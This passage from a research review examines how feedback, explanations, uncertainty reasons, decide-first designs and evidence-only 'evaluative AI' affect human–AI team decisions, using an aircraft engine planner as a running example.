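Participants in most of these experiments never learned whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found that only 10 included conditions with this feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

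When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how far to trust the AI system. For example, a planner who sees that the system was wrong three times when its explanation mentioned temperature can be more careful the fourth time.

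None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about them could explain the difference. The result for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 measurements, and it shows how well people did with explanations but not how much the explanations contributed. For example, Bansal's participants got feedback after every case and did better than the AI system, but they did equally well without explanations.

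Feedback is also less complete in the planner's job than in an experiment. If she orders the inspection, the mechanics will tell her what they found. But if she rejects the advice and the engine keeps running, she may never learn whether a bearing was wearing out, so she would mostly find out about the aid's false alarms.

### Showing what the AI system knows and the person doesn't

An ordinary attribution can include readings the planner has already considered. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an explanation designed to show what the AI system can add to the planner's own judgement.

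They measure the value of a piece of information V to a person whose decisions are D as

R(D and V) − R(D)

R is the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. Telling the planner an engine's age adds almost nothing if she already allows for it, but the aid's reading of slow drifts in vibration could add a lot if she can't see them herself. The method divides this added value among the inputs, much as Shapley attribution divides a score, and highlights the inputs that contribute most.

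Guo and colleagues tested it on 421 people, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI system's predictions. Participants could understand four of the six facts about each house, such as its living area. The researchers had rescaled the other two and labeled them "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that a system that used them would have information the participants lacked.

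With that system, seeing the prediction alone cut people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding ordinary Shapley values did not help (5.88 points), but adding the highlights as well raised the reduction to 6.94 points. The improvement of about one point is modest, but it came from changing only the explanation.

The highlights didn't help with every system. A second system was about equally accurate but used only the four facts people could understand. People who saw its highlights cut their error by 5.31 points, less than the 5.96-point average for everyone who used that system. This kind of explanation may be useful only where the AI system adds something substantial.

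Guo and colleagues built the gap in knowledge into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. A designer would also need a record of the decisions people make without help, like the one the researchers had collected for the houses. The airline might be able to get one from its planners' past decisions.

The same method can show how much of the information in an AI system's predictions people use. Guo and colleagues applied it to data from an earlier experiment on detecting faked videos. The system's predictions contained about 65% of the information available for the task. People's decisions contained about 15% when they worked alone and only about 30% when they had the system's help. The participants left much of the system's useful information unused, so making them more sceptical would have been the wrong remedy.

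### Explaining why the AI system is unsure

An explanation of why an AI system is uncertain could also help people reject its bad advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people who used a fact-checking system. Each participant saw eight claims, with the system's verdict and level of certainty for each. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research.

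One group got reasons for the verdict and another got reasons for the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between two documents. The control group got only a sentence repeating the verdict and how certain the system was. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
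| reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

People could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, but the kind of explanation made no significant difference. The group that got reasons for the uncertainty followed slightly less of both the right and the wrong advice, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. Some participants found these explanations hard to understand. One, for a claim about windmills, listed a reason for more certainty followed by two for less. People still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the control sentence, so ratings again did not match performance.

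The documents may have mattered more than the explanations. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The explanations may therefore have saved people some reading without making their judgements detectably worse, which would help a busy planner.

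Since every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. It also measured whether people accepted a verdict, not whether they would have reached the right one after more research.

### Can the person check the answer?

Fok and Weld think the results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI system's answer. Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which may not help the person do that.

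They compare the useful cases to a class of computing problems whose solutions take very long to find but are quick to check. Following a highlighted route through a maze is likewise much quicker than finding one. An answer to "Where was Albert Einstein born?" is also easy to check if the system highlights the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a source the reader trusts. But highlighting the cheerful words in a film review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the film, because the last paragraph may say it was terrible.

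A reason can fail by being plausible when the answer is wrong, as with the cheerful words, or by being bad when the answer is right. In the second case, the person may reject the correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem herself.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI system's answer in five of them, including Vasconcelos's mazes, and in all five the person and AI system together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanations didn't allow verification and the team didn't beat both the person alone and the AI system alone. In the remaining three, including two of Bansal's tasks, the team beat both, but it also did so without explanations.

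This match is suspiciously close, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations could be verified, and they could see the published studies' results. They classed Bansal's logic questions as unverifiable, although a careful reader can check a logical argument. One possible defence is that the experimenters also wrote convincing arguments for the wrong answers. But if verifiability depends that much on the reader, it will be hard to predict which explanations will help. Independent judges would need to classify the explanations before seeing any results.

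Some findings fit the account less well:

- Guo's participants couldn't verify a house price from a highlighted "Feature X", yet the highlights reduced their errors. The highlights probably told them when the system knew more than they did, which is a good reason to rely on it. This isn't a strict counterexample, because Fok and Weld's claim is about doing better than both the person and the AI system, and the reported gain was over people working alone.
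- Warren and colleagues cite a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the system listed its sources. Yet they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They can't have verified much from pages they didn't open, so the names of the sources may have been enough to influence them.
- If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, people can learn when an AI system is reliable without being able to check its current answer.

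The account therefore seems right about the most dependable way an explanation can help, but wrong that it is the only way. Some explanations let the planner check the answer, while others help her judge whether to trust the aid with this kind of engine.

The aid's message could help the planner check for a worn bearing by adding that worn bearings often shed metal into the oil, and that a mechanic can look for that metal before the next flight. But the aid may not have used that fact, so it may not be part of the rationale. Fok and Weld accept this, arguing that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the person check the answer, though faithful explanations may help her understand the system over time.

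Explanations also can't make every prediction verifiable. If an AI system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check that on the day of the hearing. An explanation that helps people check only part of an answer may still be worthwhile. Fok and Weld expect that a route covering 90% of a maze would save people enough effort to improve their results. They don't expect a single route to help much if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because people would need to see the shortest route to each one. They hadn't tested either prediction.

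### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when people see the advice. *Cognitive forcing* methods make people think about a case before they accept an answer. In the version Warren and colleagues describe, the person must make her own prediction before the AI system shows its output. This should reduce *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Deciding first also gives the planner a second opinion to compare with the aid's. Suppose the question is only whether to inspect, the aid is right 80% of the time, she is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 56 engines out of 100 and be right about 48 of those, or 86%. On the 44 where they disagree, the aid will be right about 32 and she will be right about 12. She can be somewhat more confident when they agree, and can examine the engines they disagree on more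 closely. But the aid is more likely to be right when they disagree, so she gains nothing by just insisting on her own view. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

The main drawback of deciding first is that it takes longer. Suppose she needs ten minutes to judge an engine from its records and one minute to check the aid's explanation. For 40 engines, deciding first takes 400 minutes before she sees any advice, while checking the explanations takes 40. Deciding first also loses the benefit of an explanation that is easier to check than the problem is to solve, such as a highlighted route through a maze. The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues also suggests that people work faster when the recommendation comes first.

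People may also dislike cognitive forcing. According to Fok and Weld, its drawback is that people gain accuracy but work more slowly, put in more effort or are less satisfied. It also doesn't guarantee that people will study the advice afterwards. Spillner's participants all first made their own choice, and they often spent only a few seconds on the AI system's suggestion.

The airline could limit the extra work by asking the planner to decide first only when a mistake would be expensive, when the aid's confidence is low, or for a random sample of engines. The random sample would keep her in practice and let the airline measure how often her decisions differ from the aid's.

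### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller has proposed a larger change, which he calls *evaluative AI*. The AI system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. For the left engine, the planner might see:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| inspect tomorrow | vibration has risen for twenty flights, only on this engine | the aircraft would miss a day of flights |
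| wait until next week | temperature and oil pressure are normal | at the present rate, vibration will be close to its limit |

Because the system gives no recommendation, she has to weigh the evidence herself. Fok and Weld think this may keep people from settling on one option too early. This approach also suits decisions that depend on something the system doesn't know, such as whether the airline has a spare aircraft.

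Two earlier experiments came close to this design. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that gave evidence for the two likeliest answers, but still included a recommendation. In a pilot study, people relied less on wrong advice with these explanations than with one-sided ones, but the explanations were less helpful when the advice was right. In the main experiment, accuracy was about the same with both kinds (on beer reviews, p = 0.40). In Mastrianni's trauma experiment, showing the findings without recommendations brought no clear benefit, but the display didn't sort the findings into arguments for and against each treatment, so it only partly tested Miller's idea.

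Evaluative AI would take longer to use than a recommendation, because the planner has to read about every option, including those the aid rates as unlikely. Three options would mean six sets of evidence, one for and one against each. The pilot on approach wouldn't have time to use it.

Some people would also rather have an answer than an explanation alone. Fewer of Bansal's participants found the explanations useful than found the AI system's help useful overall, and the two-sided explanations got particularly low ratings. These participants still had a recommendation, so their ratings are only weak evidence of how they would react without one.

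Leaving out the recommendation could also make decisions worse. If the aid is right 80% of the time and the planner 60%, the evidence would have to raise her accuracy by 20 points to match simply following the aid. Evaluative AI looks more promising where people are already better than the system, as they were at identifying birds, because withholding its answer hurts their accuracy less. Where the system is clearly better, a designer could keep the recommendation and show the strongest evidence against it on the same screen.
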